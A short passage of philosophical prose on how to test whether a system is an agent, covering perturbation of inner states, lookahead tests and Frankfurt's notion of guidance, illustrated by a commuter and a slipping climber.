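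The gain depends on how much of the history the observer has recorded. If the record were complete enough to reveal what the commuter expected, the gain from learning it separately would be zero, even though the expectation still caused the choice. López-Díaz and Gershenson think a stronger test is to disturb the inner state and see whether the system copes less well in new situations, particularly when what it can sense isn't enough to explain what it does. This is close to the test for real lookahead, in which researchers overwrite a prediction and see whether the choice changes. They add controls to check that the disturbance hasn't simply damaged the system or drained its energy.

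Even a system that passes all these tests can have things happen to it. The climber renews his own cells, has a lot at stake and can foresee both outcomes, but his hands still slip. The theory identifies him as an agent, but we also need something like Frankfurt's notion of guidance to explain why the slip wasn't an act of letting go.
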